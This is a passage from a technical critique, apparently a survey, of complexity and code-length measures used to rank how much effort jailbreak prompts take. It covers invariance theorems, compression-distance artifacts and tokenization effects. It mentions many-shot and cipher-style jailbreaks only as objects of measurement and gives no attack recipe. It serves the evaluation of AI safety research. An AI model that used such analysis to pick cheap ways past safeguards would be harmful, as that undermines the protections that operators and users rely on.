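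Müller proved that no such stable frequencies exist for the set of all universal machines. The proof constructs an endless chain of machines in which each one leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A random walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever without returning. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies. Averaging over such a set can remove the biases of individual machines, such as a preference for the string 10111 over 01000, although someone still has to choose the set.

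That choice brings the original problem back. Any universal machine can be changed to print x wherever it used to print y, and the reverse. The new machine is just as universal, but it ranks the two texts' complexity in the opposite order. Making the same change to every machine in a set with stable frequencies yields another set with stable frequencies, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. The proof does not establish this for methods nobody has tried yet, but the exchange of outputs is so general that it is hard to see how a purely mathematical definition could avoid it.

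Machines that nobody has rigged may still agree well in practice. Delahaye and Zenil tested this with two very different families of simple computer, the 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols and the 256 elementary cellular automata. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step according to a rule about neighbouring cells. They started the machines from plain initial conditions, such as a tape full of zeros, and counted how often each short string appeared in the output, taking frequent strings to be simple. They treated a string, its reverse and the version with 0s and 1s swapped as equally complex. They then compared the two families' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

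The correlation was 1 for strings of two and three digits, fell to 0.44 for six digits, and was 0.80 for twelve. This is evidence that different machines can agree on which strings are simplest, and it suggests that order-reversing machines are rare. But twelve binary digits are only one and a half characters of text. At that length the comparison covered only 11 of 1,056 possible groups of strings, and a rank correlation of 0.80 typically leaves about one pair in five in opposite orders. Delahaye and Zenil expect random-looking strings to keep changing places at the complex end of the ranking. They conjecture, but have not shown, that the two families converge on one order for longer strings.

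### Why the proof fails for language models

Even if someone found a family of natural machines with tiny constants, the theorem wouldn't apply to GPT-2 or Llama 2, because each step of its proof uses something a language model lacks.

The proof of the invariance theorem starts with one machine running an interpreter for another, and a language model with fixed weights can't do that. Combined with an arithmetic decoder, the model turns a string of bits into text, but no opening string of bits makes Llama 2 decode the rest as GPT-2 would. A user can ask a chatbot to imitate another system, and a long enough prompt might even lead it through a program step by step. But researchers don't search for such prompts when they calculate a code length; they use the probability that the model gives to the text.

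The proof also depends on Kolmogorov complexity being a minimum. The interpreter followed by p is one program for x on U, so the shortest program for x on U can be no longer than that. A language model's code length is the length of one particular encoding, and it stays the same even if a shorter encoding exists.

Without these two steps, no fixed number of bits is guaranteed to limit the difference between two language models' code lengths. For example, suppose model H gives heads a probability of 3/4 on every coin toss, and model T gives it 1/4. The table shows their code lengths for a run of heads.

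| Length of the run | Model H | Model T | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads | 4.2 bits | 20 bits | 15.8 bits |
| 100 heads | 41.5 bits | 200 bits | 158.5 bits |
| 1,000 heads | 415 bits | 2,000 bits | 1,585 bits |

The difference grows by 1.585 bits with every toss. It reverses for a run of tails, so 100 heads are much easier than 100 tails under H and much harder under T. On an ordinary universal machine, the two runs have almost the same complexity at any length, because "print heads 1,000 times" and "print tails 1,000 times" are about equally long.

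Real language models are much more alike than these two, but for any one of them, it is possible to build another whose code lengths differ from its own without limit. For example, a text could consist of the token to which a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary assigns the lowest probability at each step. Each of these tokens has a probability of at most 1 in 32,000, so it adds about 15 bits or more to the code length. A second model, built to assign these tokens probabilities close to 1, needs almost no bits for the same text, so the gap grows as the text gets longer. Nobody would use the second model as a reference, but because such models can exist, no theorem about language models in general can limit how much two of them disagree. That limit has to come from measurements of particular models on particular texts.

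Rathmanner and Hutter offer a remedy for short texts in their discussion of universal predictors, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. A universal predictor combines the predictions of all programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. Its predictions for a short text depend on the choice of machine, but much less so if a long body of prior knowledge comes before the text. Language models have likewise processed an enormous amount of text in training before they score a prompt, so one might expect their differences to have shrunk in the same way.

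No program can compute a universal predictor. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this creates a conflict between two standard defences of universal prediction. When critics object that the predictions depend on the machine, defenders reply that predictors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. They also cite computable approximations to answer the objection that nobody can compute the predictions. But these approximations don't always converge. Two language models trained on similar text often make similar predictions, but this theory can't guarantee that they will.

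### The inequality that does hold

One half of the relationship between complexity and code length survives, namely the upper limit that includes the size of the model. If L(x) is the code length of a text and D is the number of bits needed to describe the model, then

K(x) ≤ L(x) + D + a small constant for the decoder

For Llama 2, D is about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits if the description lists the weights. For a prompt with a code length of 100 bits, the upper bound on K(x) is then about a billion times the code length. A program that contains the prompt and prints it gives a much tighter upper bound of a few hundred bits.

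The inequality also gives only a lower bound on L(x), which is K(x) − D. For any prompt, this bound is a large negative number, so it rules nothing out. One reference model could assign a prompt 10 bits and another 1,000 bits, and both would satisfy the inequality.

Instead of listing a model's weights, one could in principle describe them by the training program, dataset and random numbers that produced them. Including the dataset makes this description longer than the list of weights. Llama 2's training data came to about 2 trillion tokens, which at just one bit per token would take almost 20 times as many bits as the 7 billion weights. If two models share the same training data and the data count as given, only the training program and the random numbers remain, and these might take a million bits or fewer. That would greatly reduce D from 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, but D would still be thousands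 of times larger than the prompt's code length.

Even a short description would not solve the problem. The coin models H and T each have a one-line description, and the difference between their code lengths can still grow without limit. Reducing D tightens the limit on K(x) but does not limit how much two models' code lengths can differ.

Another response is to treat the reference model as something the user already knows, as CC does with the conversation so far. The code length is then an upper bound on the complexity of the prompt given the model, and D disappears. This is probably the most sensible way to interpret a code length within the theory. But different reference models then represent different knowledge, so the complexity of a prompt given Llama 2 can differ from its complexity given GPT-2 by up to the number of bits needed to describe one model given the other. There is no reason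 to think this number is less than 100.

### The claim that the risk score is an upper bound

Burden and colleagues base their claim that the risk score is a conservative upper bound on another result from the same theory. For any computable distribution P of user inputs, some constant c satisfies

P(x) ≤ c × 2^(−K(x))

for every input x. They don't estimate c, but the one-sided inequality gives an idea of its size. Suppose that a program of d bits computes P. Using P itself as the model, one can encode x in −log₂ P(x) bits, so K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) + d, apart from a small constant. Rearranging this gives the inequality above with c equal to about 2^d.

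P has to describe how often users type each possible input. Computability is a mild assumption, since even a table of frequencies would qualify, but a complicated P makes c enormous. If the shortest description of P took only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c would be about 10³⁰¹.

A bound that large is uninformative. The true risk can't exceed the harm of the worst conversation, so if all the harmful conversations are about equally bad, the bound is informative only when c times the sum of their weights is less than 1. In the red-teaming data, the published sum for the plain language model is 11.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so d would have to be less than about 43 bits. For the model with rejection sampling, d would have to be less than about 73 bits, which is about nine characters of text and too few to describe the typing habits of all chatbot users.

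Without c, the score isn't an upper bound on the risk. As Bédard explains, the usual version of the theory requires that no program be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights below 1. Since the probabilities of all user inputs add up to exactly 1, some inputs must be more common than their weights imply. If these include the harmful ones, the score understates the risk. The published sums may also be too low to bound the risk even with the right c, because they cover only the harmful conversations in one dataset, and any others would add to the total.

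All of this assumes true Kolmogorov complexity. With Llama 2's code length in place of K, the inequality becomes P(x) ≤ c × p(x), where p(x) is the probability Llama 2 assigns to the input. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes which distributions can satisfy such an inequality for every P in a broad class. Solomonoff's universal distribution can, but no program can calculate its values to a chosen accuracy. Llama 2 is computable, so it can't satisfy the inequality for every computable P. For example, a distribution concentrated on texts made of Llama 2's least likely tokens exceeds Llama 2's probabilities for those texts by a factor that grows with their length.

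For a limited set of prompts, some c always exists, because a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, but c may have to be extremely large. Suppose one conversation in a million consists of the same jailbreak text, which users copy from a website, and the text takes 350 bits under the reference model. Its real frequency is about 2⁻²⁰ and its weight is 2⁻³⁵⁰, so c must be at least 2³³⁰, or about 10⁹⁹. The same text might take 300 bits under another reference model, and c could then be smaller by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

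Someone with a large log of real conversations could calculate how big c has to be for the prompts in it by dividing each recurring prompt's frequency by its weight and taking the largest result. This would be only a minimum, since a prompt too rare to recur in the log might need a larger c. Burden and colleagues report no such calculation.

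## Artifacts found in compression-based similarity studies

If theory can't limit how much two reference models disagree, we need experiments to measure the disagreement. Jailbreak researchers have run few such experiments, but researchers in a neighbouring field, who use compressed file sizes to measure how similar two files are, have about twenty years of experience with swapping compressors. They have found several ways in which compressed sizes can reflect how the compressor works rather than what the file contains, and some of these artifacts also affect code lengths for prompts.

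### A distance made from three file sizes

The usual measure in this field is the normalized compression distance, or NCD. If two files have much in common, a compressor can use the first to save space on the second, so the pair shrinks to little more than one file alone. The formula is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is x followed by y. In their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues give an example with the strings ababa, babab and abcefg, which an imaginary compressor reduces to 4, 4 and 5 bytes. The first two joined take 5 bytes, because they share a pattern, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. The first and third joined take 8 bytes, which gives (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80. Identical files should have a distance of 0, and files with nothing in common a distance of about 1.

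Cilibrasi and Vitanyi proved in *Clustering by Compression* that the NCD behaves like a proper distance, with an error that shrinks as files grow, if the compressor is "normal", meaning that it meets four conditions.

| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | C(xx) = C(x) | A second copy of a file adds nothing |
| Monotonicity | C(xy) ≥ C(x) | Adding text never makes the compressed file smaller |
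| Symmetry | C(xy) = C(yx) | The order of the two files doesn't matter |
| Distributivity | C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz) | A detour through a third file is never a shortcut |

Each condition may fail by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the file's length. This is negligible for a novel, but for a 500-bit prompt the logarithm is about 9 bits, and the theory does not specify the constant that multiplies it. A compressor could therefore be normal and still be very inaccurate on short texts.

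CC is closely related to the NCD, although it isn't a distance. When x has the smaller compressed size, the NCD's numerator is C(xy) − C(x), the extra bits needed to compress y after x. The compressor version of CC is the same difference, with the conversation so far as x and the user's new message as y. Symmetry is irrelevant here because a message always follows its history. Distributivity, which supports the NCD's triangle inequality, is also irrelevant because CC isn't used to measure distances between conversations. Idempotence matters whenever a user repeats earlier text, and monotonicity matters because a failure would give a message a negative number of bits. In *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, Borbely (2015) saw no cause for concern about monotonicity in four common compressors, but found that all four failed idempotence.

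### Early confidence that any compressor would do

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi reported that the success of their method "appears independent from the type of compressor used". Besides gzip, they mainly used bzip2, which rearranges text so that identical characters end up next to each other, and PPMZ, which predicts each character from the ones before it, much as a language model does. They supported the claim with many applications, including genomes, languages, music and handwritten digits. Using the NCD, they arranged 24 species into a family tree that matched accepted biology, and sorted 36 pieces of pop, jazz and classical music with six errors.

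Several compressors have succeeded across many fields, which shows that each can work somewhere but not that any two would rank the same pairs of files in the same order. Clustering also tests the distances only loosely, because groups can stay intact despite large errors in individual distances. Cebrián Ramos (2007), in *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, randomly replaced characters in books and genomes and found that the clusters changed little even with a lot of noise.

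*Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes a more direct test, in which Ferragina and colleagues tried 25 compressors on six biological datasets. It presents the outcome as evidence that the method is robust, although the choice of compressor affected the results. PPMd, a general-purpose compressor, and GenCompress, a specialist compressor for DNA, performed best.

Vitányi (2012), in *Information Distance*, called the method only "more-or-less robust" and added that "for genomics gzip is no good". The distance from a mitochondrial genome to itself, which should be close to 0, was between 0.002 and 0.006 with PPMZ but between 0.5 and 1 with gzip.

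### Identical files that look different

A file's distance to itself is an easy test of a compressor, because the right answer is 0. Cebrián Ramos, who later helped to devise CC, ran this test systematically with Manuel Alfonseca and Alfonso Ortega, and they published the results in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005). They took a standard collection of 18 files, including books, program code and a picture, and compared the first part of each file with itself, making that part longer and longer. The thesis gives these figures:

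| Compressor | Largest file that works | Distance to itself up to that size | Distance to itself beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32 KB | 0 to 0.1 | Jumps to about 0.9, then rises to 1 |
| bzip2 | 450 KB | 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises, to as much as 0.9 |
| PPMZ | No limit | At most 0.1043 | – |

Gzip can only point back to text within its window, the last 32 KB it has processed. Cebrián Ramos explains the jump with the seven-letter string drdobbs and a simplified gzip that writes 2 bytes for each letter or pointer. One copy of the string takes 14 bytes. If the window holds seven letters, the compressor writes the second copy as a single pointer to the first, which adds 2 bytes and gives a distance of 2/14, or 0.14. With a six-letter window, each letter of the first copy leaves the window just before the compressor reaches the same letter in the second copy. The second copy therefore adds another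 14 bytes, and the distance is 1.

Bzip2 cuts its input into blocks of up to 900 KB and compresses each block separately, so a file above 450 KB and its copy don't fit in one block. The resulting error grows more gradually than with gzip, because part of the copy still shares a block with the original.

How well a program compresses is a poor guide to this problem. With bzip2's fast setting, the test files shrank to 29% of their original size instead of 27%, but the largest combined size at which two files could be safely compared fell from 900 KB to 100 KB. With gzip's fast setting, the files shrank to 38% instead of 32%, but the limit stayed at 64 KB.

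*Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* handles the problem by applying the four conditions only to files whose doubled length fits into the window. That may not be enough, because gzip can also miss repeats within its window. A mammal's mitochondrial genome has about 18,000 letters, so at one byte per letter two copies come to 36 KB, and the first copy is still in gzip's window when the second begins. The poor results Vitányi reports for gzip therefore probably have another cause. Gzip finds repeats by looking up earlier places with the same three characters, and by default it checks at most 128 of them. DNA has only 64 possible three-letter strings, so the last 128 matching places typically go back about 8,000 letters, less than half the distance to the first copy.

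A neural compressor can miss duplication at any size. *Few-Shot Non-Parametric Learning with Deep Latent Variable Model* (2022) reports that for one image compressor, two copies of an image took 1.988 times as much space as one. The compressor treats the copies as separate images, so it can't use one to predict the other. To avoid this, the paper averages the two images instead of joining them, since averaging an image with itself gives the same image.

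These failures affect practical results. Borbely used the NCD to assign 500 malicious Android apps to four families, placing each app in the family whose single reference app was nearest. The table shows how often these assignments were correct.

| Files compared | bzip2 | zlib | LZMA | PPMZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 29.8% | 33.3% | 59.7% | 44.4% |
| Reference apps under 200 KB | 75.4% | 29.2% | 82.5% | 66.7% |
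| All apps under 200 KB | 89.7% | 37.9% | 75.9% | 75.9% |

LZMA, the compressor behind the 7-Zip program, did best on large files and bzip2 on small ones. PPMZ came closest to idempotence but was never the most accurate, so a compressor that does well on the self-distance test isn't necessarily the best choice.

Most jailbreak conversations fit easily within gzip's 32 KB window, which holds more than 5,000 English words. Some don't, such as many-shot jailbreaks, in which the user fills a very long prompt with sample exchanges. Suppose a user pastes the same 3,000 characters twice. Zlib, which has the same window, adds a few hundred bits for the second copy if the first is still within the window and thousands if it isn't, although the user's effort is the same. Language models also have context limits, and Burden and colleagues gave Llama 2 at most 2,000 tokens of the Roose conversation at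 a time.

### Overhead on short texts

Short texts are a more common problem for jailbreak research than long ones. Compressors add some bytes to every file regardless of its contents. Gzip's header and checksum, for example, take 18 bytes. This overhead cancels out in the numerator of the distance formula but not in the denominator, so all short files look alike. If the imaginary compressor from the survey also added 18 bytes, the distance between ababa and babab would fall from 0.25 to (23 − 22)/22 = 0.05, and the distance between ababa and abcefg from 0.80 to (26 − 22)/23 = 0.17.

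Overhead can also reverse rankings. Suppose one pair of files has a distance of 10/40 = 0.25 and another has a distance of 20/100 = 0.20. With 60 bytes of overhead, the distances become 10/100 = 0.10 and 20/160 = 0.125, so the first pair now has the smaller distance.

LZMA's overhead can make a compressed text larger than the original. In *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) compressed short news items and encyclopedia entries one at a time. LZMA's output was 7% larger than its input for the news items and 11.5% larger for the encyclopedia entries. Even so, LZMA sorted the texts by subject about as well as gzip did. This is plausible if the texts were similar in length, because the overhead would then lower all the distances by a similar proportion.

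In the compressor version of CC, subtraction cancels out a constant overhead for every message except the first, which needs a separate correction. Zlib's output is 8 bytes for an empty text and 24 bytes for a 16-character string without repeats. Burden and colleagues report 16 bytes for their code-like string, so they seem to have made this correction.

Another kind of overhead doesn't cancel out. Zlib has a built-in code that uses 8 bits for every ordinary character. It can also construct a custom code, with fewer bits for frequent characters, but then it has to store a table describing that code. It therefore uses a custom code only when the text is long enough to save more bits than the table takes up. If the table takes 480 bits and the custom code averages 4.5 bits per character, switching saves space for texts longer than about 137 characters.

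Now imagine two conversations. In A, the user opens with a request of 60 characters. In B, the user first types a greeting of 10 characters, the target model replies with 400 characters, and the user then makes the same request. Leaving repeated strings aside, zlib gives these counts:

| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | – | 80 bits |
| Request | 480 bits | 270 bits |
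| Total for the user | 480 bits | 350 bits |

Conversation B contains everything the user typed in A plus a greeting, yet it ranks as less effort because the target's long reply makes the custom code worthwhile. The table for that code then adds to the compressed size of the history, which CC doesn't count, while the user's request is encoded with the shorter codes. A target model that writes long replies would therefore seem easier to jailbreak than one that writes short replies. Language models don't have this flaw because they learned which characters and words are common before the conversation began.

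Zlib also outputs whole bytes, so its counts move in steps of 8 bits. One step changes the risk score by a factor of 256 and is larger than the gap between the MCCs of the context-distilled and RLHF models.

Creo and colleagues calculated an LZW compression ratio for each message on its own. Short messages hardly shrink regardless of content, and longer ones tend to shrink more, so the ratio may largely measure length. Their results fit this, because the group with more text had the lower LZW ratio both when they compared successful jailbreaks with normal conversations and when they compared the two DEF CON events. The differences in length and ratio were of similar size.

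### Better compression without a better measure

Compressors such as gzip recognise only literal repeats. Cebrián Ramos illustrates this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The same text in the two alphabets has an NCD of nearly 1 once their shared spacing and numbering are removed. A language model has learned far more about how texts relate and compresses English several times better, so it might also provide a better distance.

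*Normalized Information Distance* states that the better the compressor, the better the results should be. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi cautioned that a better compressor can move the NCD further from its ideal value, because the NCD combines three compressed sizes by subtraction and division, and the compressor may reduce them by unequal proportions. However, they had not noticed this in their own experiments.

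Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff tested the expectation with RWKV, a small language model with 169 million parameters, which they used as a compressor through arithmetic coding. They gave each test text the label of the labelled examples with the smallest NCD to it. They used 5 to 100 examples per category and repeated each test five times with 100 new texts. The table gives compressed size as a share of original size, then how RWKV's accuracy compared with that of the traditional compressors.

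| Dataset | gzip | zstandard | LZMA | RWKV 169M | RWKV's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news items) | 78.5% | 74.3% | 107.0% | 24.8% | Higher |
| 20News (forum posts) | 59.3% | 59.6% | 68.5% | 20.4% | About the same |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 82.4% | 78.5% | 111.5% | 24.8% | Lower |

RWKV compressed AG News and DBpedia equally well, and both times its output was less than a third of the size of gzip's. Yet it classified AG News better than gzip did and DBpedia worse, so the compression rate can't explain which compressor classifies better.

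Hurwitz and colleagues then repeated the test with two other language models of similar size, GPT-2 117M and OPT 125M. Both compressed the texts about as well as RWKV had, and both again beat gzip on AG News and lost to it on DBpedia. Language models that differ in design and training can therefore agree with each other and still be less accurate than a simple compressor. The same could be true in jailbreak research, where GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 2 agreed on the order of three example conversations but zlib ordered them differently.

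A 2025 follow-up by the same researchers included newer models such as Llama 3 and was subtitled "Better compression yet worse accuracy". In the 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues suggest that the results are probably unpredictable because calculating an NCD means joining two unrelated texts. A language model has seen few such combinations in training, so it may fail to use what the texts have in common. If this is right, CC should be less affected, because a message is related to the conversation before it.

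Better compression does not guarantee a better measure for CC either. Llama 2 predicts ordinary English better than GPT-2 does, but CC computed with Llama 2 is not necessarily more accurate about which of two prompts takes a user more effort. Similarity researchers could discover their mistakes because they already knew that a file is identical to itself and what subject each news item covered. The jailbreak studies have no comparable record of how much effort each prompt took.

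The survey also measures how much accuracy depends on the researcher's other choices. Hurwitz and colleagues took a standard method, gzip with the NCD and the single nearest example, and varied the compressor, the formula, the way of combining files and the rule for choosing a label. With the same amount of training data, the best combination raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for Android malware, 17 points for AG News and 61.9 points for images of handwritten digits. Raising the compression level of one compressor, zstandard, improved accuracy in 82 of 110 set-ups, but only by 1.6 points on average. For the digits, adding two images pixel by pixel instead of joining them end to end raised accuracy from 27% to 85%. How a researcher presents the data to the compressor can therefore matter far more than how well the compressor works. A researcher who calculates CC has to make similar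 choices about how to present a conversation to the reference model.

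## How tokenizers and scoring choices change the count

A language model usually comes with its own tokenizer, a program that cuts a prompt into tokens before the model scores it. The tokenizers for GPT-2 and Llama 2 cut the same prompt in different places. Researchers also choose a unit for the result, a format for the conversation and a way to handle long histories. The tokenizer and these choices can all change the count even when the model's weights stay the same, but they can reorder the effort ranking only if the size of the change differs between prompts.

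### How a tokenizer cuts a text

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A program starts with a large body of text and a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. To tokenize a new prompt, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the order the program found them, which gives every text exactly one standard tokenization.

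The merges depend on the text the developers used and on the size of the vocabulary, which is about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 32,000 for Llama 2. Tokenizers also split the text at places such as spaces and punctuation before merging. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-2 and the Llama 3 models use different rules for this splitting. The resulting tokens often don't match the structure of words. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer divides "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing".

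Tokenizer differences can't explain all the disagreement between reference models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use the same tokenizer, yet the gap between the code-like string and the two-step request is three times as large under GPT-3.

### Bits per token and bits per byte

Suppose two reference models both need 100 bits to encode a text, but one tokenizer splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. The first model uses 5 bits per token and the second uses 4. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the bits per token, so it is 32 for the first model and 16 for the second, even though both assign the text the same probability.

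Averaging per token can therefore reverse a ranking when only the tokenizer changes. In the following invented example, two attacks are each 80 bytes long, and each attack's total is the same under both models.

| Unit | Attack A | Attack B | Easier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits, both models | 100 | 110 | A |
| Bits per byte, both models | 1.25 | 1.38 | A |
| Bits per token, first tokenizer (20 and 20 tokens) | 5.0 | 5.5 | A |
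| Bits per token, second tokenizer (20 and 25 tokens) | 5.0 | 4.4 | B |
| Perplexity, first tokenizer | 32 | 45 | A |
| Perplexity, second tokenizer | 32 | 21 | B |

This could happen if attack B contains a rare word that the second tokenizer splits into many small pieces. Given the first pieces, a model can often predict the rest easily, which lowers the average.

Bits per byte avoids the problem because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But it can rank texts of different lengths differently from total bits, as it did for the fictional scene. Two prompts that look identical on screen can also have different numbers of bytes. *Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) points out that UTF-8, the usual format for text, can store "î" either as a single character of two bytes or as an "i" followed by a separate accent, which takes three bytes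 in total. Researchers should therefore convert all prompts to one form before scoring them.

The jailbreak studies use several units. Burden and colleagues use total bits, which is the safest choice for comparing reference models. Creo and colleagues use a mean, probably per token, so a different tokenizer alone could have changed their ranking of messages. Boreiko and colleagues use perplexity, but with the same scorer for every attack.

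Creo and colleagues also report the number of tokens per byte, which depends on the tokenizer and not on the model's predictions. This is a doubtful measure of effort in a multilingual dataset because the same tokenizer can shorten text by different factors in different languages (*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, 2025). A request in a language that was rare in the tokenizer's training text may take many more tokens than its English translation, although a native speaker finds it just as easy to write. The same objection applies to the study that measured a jailbreak's complexity by the number of tokens it adds to the prompt.

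### Many ways to cut the same text

Total bits avoid the problem of units, but the usual way of calculating them leaves out part of the text's probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens: a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. A model with this vocabulary can produce the text "cab" as one token, as ca + b, as c + ab, or as c + a + b. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all four, but the usual score counts only the standard tokenization, which here is the single token.

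Suppose the model gives the single token a probability of 12% and the other three ways 4% in total. The usual code length is then −log₂ 0.12, or 3.06 bits, while the full probability of 16% gives 2.64 bits. In general, if s is the share of the text's probability that belongs to the standard tokenization, then

overstatement = −log₂ s

The usual score counts only the tokenizer's default split of a text into tokens, so it is too high when the model gives other splits some of the text's probability. If the default split holds 99% of that probability, the score is too high by about 0.01 bits. The error is 1 bit if the share is a half and about 10 bits if it is a thousandth. Because the share varies from text to text, this error can change how attacks rank.

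Calculating the full sum over tokenizations is rarely possible. The abstract of Geh and colleagues' paper has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary. They proved that, for language models in general, computing the exact sum is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Researchers therefore estimate the sum from samples. According to *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025), the simplest method is to let the model generate text and count how often it matches the prompt. For a 100-bit prompt, that would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts per match.

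Chirkova and colleagues sample only tokenizations of the given text. Their program moves through the text in blocks, which are roughly words. For each block, the language model scores up to 128 ways of cutting it, and the program picks one at random in proportion to the scores. This produces a complete tokenization and the probability q of picking it. The program then divides the model's probability p for that tokenization by q. The expected value of p/q is the full sum, because dividing by q gives more weight to tokenizations that the program rarely picks. They average p/q over 30 samples for each text.

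The table shows some of their results for the smallest GPT-2 and for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column applies the measured rates to a text of 200 characters.

| Text | Reference model | Usual code length, bits per character | Overstatement | In 200 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.94 | 0.30% | 0.6 bits |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 1.11 | 0.45% | 1.0 bits |
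| Twitter | GPT-2 | 1.96 | 1.56% | 6.1 bits |
| Twitter | BLOOM | 1.79 | 1.32% | 4.7 bits |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.02 | 1.99% | 4.1 bits |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.90 | 0.23% | 0.4 bits |
| French | BLOOM | 0.80 | 0.10% | 0.2 bits |
| Chinese | BLOOM | 1.21 | 0.46% | 1.1 bits |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 0.88 | 1.00% | 1.8 bits |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.24 | 1.31% | 3.3 bits |
| Python code | BLOOM | 0.51 | 0.56% | 0.6 bits |
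| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.61 | 0.98% | 1.2 bits |

These percentages are small, but a few bits can change an effort ranking. The error for a tweet is 6.1 bits, which is more than the 4.3-bit difference between the MCCs of the context-distilled and RLHF models. Those MCCs come from short, plain questions, though, and at the rate for Wikipedia the error for a 40-character question would be only 0.2 bits. The error can also change with the reference model. For the speeches, it is about 4 bits under GPT-2 and almost nothing under BLOOM.

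*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) had earlier found gaps of a similar size. Cao and Rimell trained a model on English news and calculated perplexity per word, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Counting other tokenizations of the same text made little difference for news but reduced perplexity by up to 1.9% for abstracts of scientific papers. The effect looks smaller in bits, because a 1.9% reduction is only about 0.03 bits per word, or 3 bits per hundred words.

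### Ciphers, misspellings and other unusual text

Most of the error comes from a few words. In the Wikipedia sample, Chirkova and colleagues found that their program chose the standard tokenization with a probability above 99.9% for 90% of the blocks. The probability was below one half for only 0.7% of them, such as "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine". In an example from Geh and colleagues, Gemma's tokenizer splits "tongueless" into "tong", "uel" and "ess". That split has 47% of the word's probability, while the split into "tongue" and "less" has 52%. In their other example, the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the standard tokenization has 0.04% of the probability, so the usual score is about 11 bits too high, which could be enough to reverse the ranking of two short attacks.

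Attacks often contain ciphers, misspellings, program code or languages other than English, so it matters whether the error is larger for these than for plain English. The evidence for languages and code is mixed. BLOOM's error was larger for Basque and Urdu, which had little training text, but tiny for French, and it was larger for C++ than for Python. When Geh and colleagues let models write freely, most of the nonstandard tokenizations were in code and in languages other than English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares models' outputs when the same text is split into standard tokens, random tokens or single letters. It finds that robustness varies by language. This result concerns behaviour rather than code length, but it is another reason not to assume that one correction fits every language.

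The tweets are the closest evidence for misspellings, and under GPT-2 their percentage error was about three and a half times as large as Wikipedia's. None of these measurements covers ciphers, but the error there is probably large. A cipher has no familiar words to make one cut score higher than the others, and Cao and Rimell found that the error tends to grow with the tokenizer's uncertainty, meaning how evenly its scores are spread over the possible cuts (the rank correlation was 0.57 for English).

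Under GPT-2, the code-like string that Burden and colleagues scored came out 5 bits above the two-step request. Summing over all tokenizations would reverse their order if the standard tokenization had less than about 3% of the string's probability and nearly all of the request's. Under Llama 2, the gap is 19 bits, so the standard tokenization's share of the string's probability would have to be below one in 500,000. Summing can only lower a count, and it lowers the counts of unusual text most, so the usual score probably exaggerates how much harder a cipher is than plain English.

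One result suggests the error may be much larger, even for ordinary text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) processed 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text one byte at a time, keeping the most probable partial tokenizations at each step. Code length fell from 0.76 to 0.64 bits per byte for Llama 3.2 1B (16%) and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B (19%), compared with a reduction of 0.45% for GPT-2 on Wikipedia in the earlier study. At the Llama rates, the code length of a 200-byte prompt would be off by about 25 bits.

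The two results are hard to reconcile. Over 4,000 bytes the difference is about 500 bits, which would leave the standard tokenization with about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the total probability. Geh and colleagues tested three other models and never found a total meaningfully above the standard tokenization's probability. The text may explain part of the difference, since this version of Wikipedia has spaces around punctuation and special marks in place of some hyphens. The sample is also a single short passage. Until someone explains the difference, researchers who rank attacks by small gaps should calculate both scores for their own prompts.

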